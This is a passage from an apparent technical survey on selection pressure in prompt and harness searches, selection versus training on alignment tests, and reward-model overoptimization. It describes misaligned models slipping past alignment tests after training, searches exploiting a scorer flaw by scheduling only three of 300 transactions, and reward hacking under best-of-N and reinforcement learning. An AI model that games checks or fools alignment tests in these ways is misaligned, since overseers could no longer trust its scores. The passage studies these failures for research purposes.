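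### Prompt and harness searches in 2026

Prompt searches often use far fewer examples than the image benchmarks did. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) compares validation gains with results on questions not used in the search, for two methods. In GEPA, a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt. In SkillOpt, a language model edits a file of instructions, and the method keeps only edits that improve the validation score. Giummarra and colleagues ran both methods on HotpotQA and on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The searches compared candidates on 50 or 100 questions, and the final tests used 500 for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500.

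| Model | Benchmark | Method | Validation gain (points) | Test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 (kept the original prompt) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
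| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

GEPA's validation gains also count formatting and completed calls, so they are only roughly comparable with its test gains. Even so, they predicted the test gains poorly. On MATH-500, two searches with DeepSeek each gained 6.0 points in validation, but one gained 5.6 points on the test and the other only 0.4.

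Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much each DeepSeek search could have gained by luck. They took the question-by-question differences between the winner and the starting version, subtracted the average difference, flipped the signs at random, and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the search had tried. For SkillOpt on MATH-500, which tried 20 candidates on 50 questions, the median simulated gain was 6.2 points, slightly more than the actual gain. GEPA on MATH-500 compared only three candidates on 100 questions, and only 5% of simulations gained more than 4.9 points. Its actual gain of 6.0 points was therefore more likely to be real, and most of it carried over to the test.

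In the largest reversal, Qwen3.8-27B gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA in validation but lost 3.2 on the test, which luck can't easily explain. The original prompt scored 62.0% in validation and 82.2% on the test. That gap is too large to come from a random choice of 100 questions, so the two evaluations probably also differed in how they ran or scored the model. The edit may have fixed a problem that occurred only in validation.

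Giummarra and colleagues identified the probable cause of DeepSeek's 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA. SkillOpt had accepted an instruction to include qualifying details, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the benchmark's answer was "8,211". The edit raised the validation score by only 0.8 points, which was enough for the search to keep it.

A gain that holds up on a fresh test may still reflect little improvement in ability. When DeepSeek used GEPA's prompt on MATH-500 instead of the original, 18 answers went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 4 went the other way. Under the original prompt, 12 of those 18 had no readable final answer, and the other 6 were correct but in the wrong format. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt had fixed a mathematical error.

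*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) offers weaker evidence from a harness search with 60 candidates and 130 validation examples. Scoring every candidate on all 130 examples led to an average of 48.6% on unused test examples, while scoring on about a fifth of them and choosing a new subset each round led to 49.3%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the full search may have overfitted, but each figure varied by about 0.8 points across only three runs, so the difference could easily be chance. In a comparison using the same amount of evaluation, drawing a new random subset each round also did better than keeping one fixed subset, 48.2% to 47.2%. However, changing the subset exposes the search to more examples, which could improve results even without reducing overfitting.

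Weak selection therefore gives some protection against overfitting. In a single choice among 80 fixed harnesses, luck can raise the winner's score by at most 8.5 points on average with 300 questions, and by less than 0.7 with 50,000. But 8.5 points is more than most of the searches by Giummarra and colleagues gained in validation, so a search on a few hundred questions can show a large improvement even if it has barely selected for quality. In the running example, testing the winner on 300 unused questions takes only 300 answers, compared with the 24,000 used in the search. The result still has an error of nearly 3 points, but it isn't biased upwards, provided that nobody uses it to choose the next harness.

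## Choosing among trained models compared with training on the same metric

A metric can mislead developers even if they measure it perfectly, because it may not capture what they want. They can use such a metric to choose among finished models, or they can add it to the loss during gradient training. Some alignment researchers argue that these two uses differ in kind, not just in how much optimization pressure they apply. If they differed only in amount, hard enough selection should produce the same failures as training.

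### Passing a test by selection and by training

In the example, a developer wants an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails the test, and repeats until a model passes.

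Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The general rule is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In the example, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1.

Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. Suppose also that any misaligned model that fails the test could pass after a small change to its weights that leaves it misaligned. Gradient training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, the ratio in the formula falls to 1, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. Unlike the 50% figure, which follows from the rules of probability, this 10% figure depends on a prediction about how gradient training behaves.

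Choosing a trained model that passes the test applies the same number of bits of optimization, measured by pass rate, as training on the test. Of the original models, 18% pass, so choosing one that passes applies log₂(1/0.18), or about 2.5 bits, and takes 5.6 training runs on average. Training on the test applies about the same number of bits because it raises the pass rate from 18% to nearly 100%.

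Selection keeps the passing models in their original proportions, and no other process can reach a 100% pass rate with a smaller KL divergence from the starting distribution. Training moves further from that distribution, with a KL divergence of at least 3.0 bits when counting only whether models are aligned and whether they pass. It also gets a worse result, raising the share of misaligned models that pass from 9% to 90%.

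The argument assumes that the test has not shaped the distribution the candidates come from. An employer who asks applicants to translate an unexpected French sentence will mostly find French speakers. If the job advertisement includes the sentence, applicants who don't speak French can pass by looking up the translation.

Formal guarantees need a similar assumption. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent what developers want as a large collection of requirements and test a model on a random sample of them. Suppose a model misses more than 5% of all the requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, it has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of 120 sampled requirements with 35 examples each.

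That guarantee covers one model, fixed before anyone draws the sample. If a developer tests 20 bad models on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Testing each model on 240 requirements brings that chance back below 5%. As with validation scores, choosing among a few dozen finished models therefore does little damage.

### Weak tests and related ideas

Selection helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Combining tests can help. In the original example, a model that passed two tests with independent errors would have 9:1 odds of being aligned, or a 90% chance. Two passes provide less evidence if the tests share a blind spot.

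The training ideas may also succeed or fail together, since the same research community tends to produce them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, its chance of being aligned is still 50%. But a failure is now evidence against all the ideas, so if the second model is the first to pass, its chance of being aligned is only 10%, and if the third is the first to pass, its chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until something passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test, because selection can help only when some ideas on the list work and others don't.

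Even if nobody has trained on a metric, some candidates may score well on it for bad reasons. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained pools of 48 networks on biological prediction tasks and compared ways of choosing among them. One method favoured networks with low internal activity, which the researchers had expected to indicate good performance on new data. On a task involving variants of the enzyme amylase, its typical choice was a network with 99.8% of its units inactive. That network gave almost the same prediction for every variant, so it was useless for ranking them. In all 20 repetitions, it still had a lower average error than the network chosen by validation score, because the new variants were so different that a constant guess was hard to beat.

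Validation scores were also unreliable on some tasks. The correlation between the networks' validation ranking and their ranking on new data was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting molecular properties, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

### When training on the test gives better odds

Critics of the argument also dispute the sharp divide between using a test to choose among trained models and training on it. They argue that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so these signals have already influenced any starting distribution. Training on a test also makes a pass less informative, but it may make more of the models aligned, and the final odds in the formula depend on both.

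In the example, training on the test makes a pass worthless as evidence. Training would still be better than selection if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. This might happen if training used the test early, while the model was too weak to get around it and before its goals were fixed.

Selection also requires more training runs, because it discards finished models. A developer who can do only two training runs, and who uses the second model if both fail, gets an aligned model 17% of the time. With five runs, this rises to 32%. Training on the test would beat two-run selection if it raised the share of aligned models to 20%.

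These objections show that selection isn't always the better choice, but they don't refute the narrower claim that a pass is usually weaker evidence after training on the test. Both sides use invented figures, so we can't tell from their arguments which effect is larger for real models.

### How many rounds of selection approach training

The critics suggest using test failures to learn which training ideas to drop. This is more efficient than drawing ideas at random, but the test then begins to influence which candidates are produced.

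Suppose that of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, 9 produce misaligned models that always fool the test, and 81 produce misaligned models that always fail. Aligned models fail 10% of the time by chance. In each round, the developer trains a model from every idea, keeps the ideas whose models passed, and copies them to refill the list. After one round, half the ideas on the list are good. Each later round removes another tenth of the good ideas but none of those that fool the test, so after n rounds the odds are

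10 × 0.9ⁿ : 9

The share of good ideas falls to 28% after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. After 22 rounds it is below the original 10%.

The result would be the opposite if misaligned models passed only by chance. Each round would be a new independent test, and two rounds would raise the share of good ideas to 90%. Repeated selection therefore averages out the test's random mistakes but amplifies its consistent ones.

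If each round also makes small changes to the surviving models, selection can discover new ways to pass. With enough rounds, it turns into gradient training. Suppose a test gives a smooth score, and a search tries random nudges εz to a model's d weights in both directions, as MeZO does, but simply keeps the better result each time. If z has d independent standard normal entries and ε is small, the average progress per round in the direction of the gradient is

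ε√(2/π) ≈ 0.8ε

On an even slope, T rounds move the model about 0.8εT along the gradient and about ε√(dT) sideways in a random direction. If the search uses more rounds with smaller nudges, keeping the total progress the same, the sideways drift approaches zero. In the limit, the search follows the same path as gradient training and can find the same small changes that defeat a test.

Getting close to this limit may take billions of rounds. Progress exceeds drift only when T is more than about 1.6d, which would be 14 billion rounds for the model in the running example. MeZO's results suggest that far fewer rounds can be enough when only a few directions matter, but an outer loop with 80 candidates still exerts much less optimization pressure than gradient training of the weights.

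A search can nevertheless exploit a weak metric in a few hundred attempts if its proposer is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to correct unwanted behaviour in small language models. The agents saw benchmark scores but no test examples, and used the scores to design their next methods. One team tried to stop a model from obeying malicious instructions hidden in its input. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on the single benchmark that guided the search. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

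Three more teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team guided by a different benchmark for resisting harmful requests. The winning methods' average change on other benchmarks was close to zero.

Searches guided by three to five benchmarks at once did much better. For all ten kinds of unwanted behaviour that Chen and colleagues studied, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the search had not used. However, the top method may be little better than the median one. In separate conversations testing resistance to hidden instructions, scored from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 7.8, the median method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. This comparison covered only four methods for each of two problems.

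### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning on a proxy reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection and training each optimize the same imperfect metric harder. The selection was among a language model's answers, not among whole models. The metric was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the study replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion weights and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its preferences.

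Best-of-N generated N answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to earn a high proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gain in gold score with the curves

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

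reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. In both curves, α raises the gain and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

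Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. KL divergence counts every change in a model's output, whether or not it affects the reward, so this difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a weaker optimizer. If a model begins half its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it always do so, the KL divergence rises by 1 bit with no gain in quality. A small, well-chosen change can also have a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

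Reinforcement learning and best-of-N look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-N, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

Best-of-N can therefore overoptimize even though the proxy has not shaped the pool of answers. This is consistent with the 50% calculation, which uses a fixed pass mark. Increasing N in effect raises the pass mark, and the proxy's errors may be more common among the highest scores. Independent, normally distributed noise would reduce the gain but could not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's less reliable predictions on answers unlike those it was trained on.

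This suggests replacing the proxy as optimization proceeds. If developers train a new proxy on fresh feedback at each of k equal stages, the reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gain of βd ln k. This holds if α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across stages. Repeated rounds are therefore less dangerous when the metric improves along with the candidates.

### Later results on the two methods

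*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that selection and training can fail for the same reason. It treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, raising the minimum score for selection increases the average true quality of the selected answers without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extremely good answers, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and average quality falls back to its level before selection.

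Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence has a similar weakness. When extreme errors in the proxy reward are common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing a few answers that it greatly overrates, with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that mostly seemed to have few extreme scores, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

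*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found in simulations that true reward under best-of-N also eventually fell as N grew. Limiting N reduced this decline, as did favoring high-scoring answers at random instead of always taking the top one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also applies to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

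Mroueh's limit on the gain from a given KL divergence applies to both selection and training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a second limit, which comes from the data behind the proxy. They prove that when the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

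where K is the KL divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithmic limit by only 37%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest gain from best-of-N grew roughly with √(ln M), and so did the gain from an idealized form of reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fitted about equally well.

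The idealized version only changes the probabilities of answers the original model had already produced. Aouad and colleagues did not train the language model's weights, so their experiments don't test whether gradient training exploits flaws in a proxy that selection would not.

Training can change the answers available for selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a case where reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards makes the best of many answers worse. To fix this, it proposes training the model on the quality of its best answer out of several, which improved best-of-N results on programming tasks.

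## Search guided by a language model

Keeping the best of 80 candidate prompts gives about 6.3 bits of selection, whether the candidates are strings of random characters or prompts written by a language model. The random strings will all be gibberish, while the language model may produce a good prompt within its first few attempts. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how good a result to expect when a language model proposes them. The model has already learned a lot about writing prompts and programs. It may also be able to use traces, the records of what earlier candidates did on each question, to aim its next proposal at a particular failure.

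### Dividing up the bits

Let G be the set of harnesses at least as good as the search's winner. Let U be the chance that random text falls in G, Q the chance that a proposal written without any feedback does, and R the chance that a proposal does once the proposer has read the traces. Then

log₂(1/U) = log₂(Q/U) + log₂(R/Q) + log₂(1/R)

The left side measures how rare the winner is relative to random text. On the right, log₂(Q/U) comes from the proposer's prior knowledge, log₂(R/Q) comes from the traces, and the remainder, log₂(1/R), comes from selection by score.

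Suppose random text falls in G once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, a blind proposal once in 64, and an informed proposal once in 4. The winning harness then represents 1,000 bits relative to random text and 6 bits relative to blind proposals. Of the 1,000 bits, 994 come from prior knowledge, 4 from the traces and 2 from selection. Scoring about four informed candidates would be enough to find such a harness.

The 1,000-bit figure is invented, but prior knowledge will account for most of the bits in any such calculation that starts from random text. By the earlier estimates for a 500-token prompt, knowing how to write readable prose contributes about 6,800 bits before the search begins.

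The effects of traces and selection are harder to separate, because in most searches the proposer edits the best candidates so far. Each round of selection therefore changes what the proposer writes in the next. Experiments can still estimate how much each contributes by removing one at a time.

### What the proposer already knows

One way to test the proposer's prior knowledge is to ask it for many independent solutions, show it no results, and keep the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with three evolutionary ones, in which a model repeatedly edits the better programs found so far. The experiments used GPT-5-mini on three computer-systems tasks and two geometry problems. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, mainly because its prompt included earlier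 programs.

At equal token cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps improving the result for longer on this problem.

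On the other four tasks, then, showing the model earlier programs added little. Those tasks may still have needed considerable selection, because the budgets covered thousands of independent samples, and taking the best of 8,000 amounts to about 13 bits of selection. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because at the largest budget its scores had nearly levelled off while those of the evolutionary methods were still rising.

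Selection also spread programs that exploited a flaw in one of the scorers. On a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolutionary method appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited this flaw. When Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the factor fell to 1.02.

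*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on four of them. A method that showed the model earlier working programs, chosen at random regardless of score, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

People's knowledge can also enter through the prompt and the formulation of the problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains expert hints. The system matched a previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three when most of the hints were removed. On another problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger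 class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482.

A language model isn't always the best proposer. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes, and compares methods by how much information their codes can hold, added up over eight problem sizes. The language-model search reached 704, and random search with an equal budget reached 299. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates by fixed rules, reached 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, compared with 213,000 for the language-model search. It used the same kind of formula as the language model, so much of the advantage over random search may have come from the choice of formula. But the totals don't reflect how well the codes correct errors, which the language-model search was also meant to improve.

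### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompt search that relies heavily on traces. It works on a system with one or more prompts and a fixed model, and divides the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, GEPA picks an existing candidate and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set. A language model then reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and any evaluator comments, such as compiler errors. It describes what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.

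GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set.

GEPA chooses which candidate to edit next from a Pareto set. For each example in the selection set, it records which candidates have the best score so far. It drops any candidate if another scores at least as well on every example and better on some. It then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples. A prompt that solves a few unusual questions can survive even if its average score is poor. On four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the top scorer, which tended to get stuck on one strategy.

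One of the systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching for documents twice. The original instruction for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote it to add that the first search often covers just one of the people or things involved, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. A reader could draw these general lessons from a handful of failures.

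Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (runs of the system on one example) for each benchmark. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
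| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO by an average of 6 points. On IFBench it found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, about 35 times fewer than GRPO used. Most of GEPA's rollouts only score candidates on the selection set. The language model can learn only from rollouts on the feedback set, and GEPA needed between 79 and 737 of those to reach its best results.

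The scores alone can't explain this lead. With right-or-wrong scoring, 24,000 rollouts could supply up to 24,000 bits to GRPO, while GEPA's scores could supply at most about 7,000. GEPA's advantage must come largely from the traces and the language model's prior knowledge. Much of the information in GEPA's prompts also seems to concern the tasks rather than one model's quirks, because prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

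The comparison is weaker evidence about longer training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts with GRPO, and GRPO was already 6 points ahead on AIME-2025. The results support the conclusion that GEPA learns more than GRPO from a small number of rollouts.

Gains were smaller or less reliable in later tests. Giummarra and colleagues found that GEPA helped on competition mathematics but not on HotpotQA. Their version of HotpotQA supplied the relevant paragraphs and some distracting ones, so the model did not need advice about searching. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, GEPA did not find a better one.

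Lee and colleagues compared several methods on text classification, using the same proposer and number of evaluations. GEPA's best candidate scored 40.2% on the examples used for the search, while the best independent proposal scored 44.2%. Their own method, Meta-Harness, reached 56.7%.

### What the traces add

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why a learner can learn more from language feedback than from a score. If a solution has L steps with S options each, and the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right, the difficulty grows as Sᴸ. If the learner is also told which step went wrong first, it can fix one step at a time, and the difficulty grows as S × L. If it is told the correct version of that step, the difficulty grows as L. For six steps with ten options each, the three values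 are a million, 60 and 6.

The result assumes that learners interpret the feedback correctly. A trace usually doesn't mark the first mistake, so the proposer has to find it. How much the proposer learns therefore depends on how well it diagnoses failures.

Lee and colleagues measured the value of traces by changing what their proposer could read. When it could read only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, the median new harness scored 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model left the median almost unchanged at 34.9%, but access to the full traces raised it to 50.0%. Selecting the best harness at the end can't change the median, so the traces must have improved the proposals.

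The best harness written without traces or summaries scored 41.3%, well below the median for harnesses written with traces. If each version of the search produced about 40 harnesses, as Lee and colleagues' main run did, traces made a score of 50% at least roughly 20 times as likely. That is at least about 4 bits of optimization pressure, about as much as keeping the best of 20 candidates.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports a similar effect on questions that require searching a large collection of documents. Removing traces of individual functions, along with the guidance based on them, cut the success rate from 36% to 18%. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one run of each version and 50 test questions, and the change also removed a limit on edit size.

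Traces can also make overfitting worse. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a prompt search did better when the proposer saw only the average validation score than when it saw traces from individual validation examples. The two findings are compatible if the proposer learns from one set of examples and the search selects on another. GEPA keeps these sets separate, and its language model reads traces only from the feedback set.

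### How much the scores add

Luo and colleagues removed the scores instead. Their searches are the source of the running example's 80 proposals and 300 questions. They ran each combination of four benchmarks and two evolutionary systems three times. The table gives the average test scores, in percent, of the harnesses that each strategy returned.

| Use of scores | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
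| None, returning the last working harness | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Only to pick a winner after the search | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Throughout, on a random half of the questions | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Throughout, on all the questions | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Sparse during the search, with extra tests for the leaders | 70.8 | 72.3 |

Unguided proposals improved little during a search, but with ShinkaEvolve, picking the best one still gained 17 of the 19 points that full scoring gained. With AdaEvolve, picking the best one gained only 5 of 12 points, and feedback during the search added the other 7.

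Part of ShinkaEvolve's 17-point gain came from avoiding very bad harnesses. On HotpotQA, the three harnesses returned without scoring averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so at least one must have been almost useless. Rejecting a broken program takes far less than 6.3 bits. AdaEvolve's gain from feedback came mostly from one benchmark, HoVer, where scores rose from 56% to 77%. HoVer results varied by about 10 points between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

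Scoring on half the questions came close to full scoring, and the sparse method described earlier did slightly better than full scoring.

A search can also find good candidates early. In Hong and colleagues' searches, the best validation score averaged 71.5% after three candidates and 74.2% after 15. Choosing one of three candidates provides at most 1.6 bits of information. However, the proposer started with an advantage because Hong and colleagues gave it a library of reusable harness components. Later rounds still helped, since the eventual winner on four of the six benchmarks first appeared in round 10 or later.

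Some of the progress late in a search comes from ordinary tuning of numerical settings. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines programs from partway through evolutionary searches on mathematical problems. Tuning one such program with a standard hyperparameter search often produced a result as good as or better than the best program from the whole run. On these problems, the language model was most useful early, when it was changing the program's structure.

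### Better harnesses or more attempts

A harness search runs the model many times on the same tasks, and some runs will succeed by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore compared harness search with simply retrying the tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line, and allowed every method five attempts per task.

Parallel sampling makes the attempts independently, while sequential refinement shows the model its previous attempt before each new one. Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks, and harness scaling revises a separate one for each task. The table shows each method's average success rate (%) across three models, with and without access to the tests that decide whether a task has been solved.

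| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. With tests, it scored 12 points lower than parallel sampling, but this gap exaggerates the difference. Parallel sampling can submit whichever of its five attempts passes, while the 69.7% for harness evolution is a success rate for single attempts. When one success in five attempts is enough, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, which is still lower than parallel sampling.

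A better harness could still be worth more than extra attempts, because it would keep helping on new tasks without further search. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, choosing among them on 10 and testing the winners on the other 34. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. But these searches were small, with only five rounds. Hong and colleagues ran 15-round searches on six other benchmarks, which raised the average on tasks not used in the search by 10.9 points over the initial harnesses. They did not compare this gain with the gain from spending the same budget on repeated attempts.

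The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. Scores depend on how efficiently a player completes each level compared with people. With up to 2,000 actions per game, replacing sequential refinement with harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, an increase of about 80% for each model.

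These gains came from adapting a harness to each game, and Wang and colleagues did not test a shared harness evolved for all the games. The agent could rewrite its memory, skills and tools at any point while playing, so its improvement came mostly from its knowledge and what it observed in the game, and selection among finished candidates played almost no part. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise only its memory, it reached 59.3, so the skills and tools it wrote accounted for about half of its improvement.

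On Terminal-Bench, harness scaling beat sequential refinement by only 2.5 points without tests and lost to it by 1.4 with them. The choice of method doesn't explain the contrast with the games, and Wang and colleagues point to differences between the tasks. Agents already solved most Terminal-Bench tasks, and a command line and a basic prompt were enough for nearly all of those, so a new harness could add little. The games left more room for improvement, had unfamiliar rules, and gave detailed feedback after each action.

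*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a harness can achieve something that more attempts can't. On one HotpotQA question, the original harness used the question itself as its second search query and never found the necessary article in 128 attempts. An optimized harness searched for a name it had just retrieved, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from a fixed description, more attempts could replace most of the optimized harness's gain. That harness raised the success rate of single attempts by 25 points, but its lead shrank to 3 points when each system had 64 attempts.

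A single harness can also help with many tasks if they share the same difficulties. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a search like GEPA's to adapt harnesses for three small models on seven routine business tasks, and improved 16 of the 21 model-task pairs. On a budget-approval task, one small model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, compared with 97.3% for a much larger model with the original harness. The new harness supplied a fixed plan, removed unnecessary tools and blocked repeated messages. Gains were largest when examples of a task followed the same workflow, because the proposer could work out the procedure once and write it into the harness.

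## Whether outer loops can build goal-directed structure

The harness that improved budget approvals followed a fixed plan, whereas a system with goal-directed structure would have to choose its own plan by predicting the results of each action. Judging whether an outer loop can build such structure requires a way to recognise it. Researchers have defined goal-directedness both by a system's internal workings and by its behaviour.

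### Definitions and three test cases

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer.

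MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, look only at behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, some cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it −1. An imperfect pursuer of this goal would choose each action d with a probability proportional to

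exp(β × U(d))

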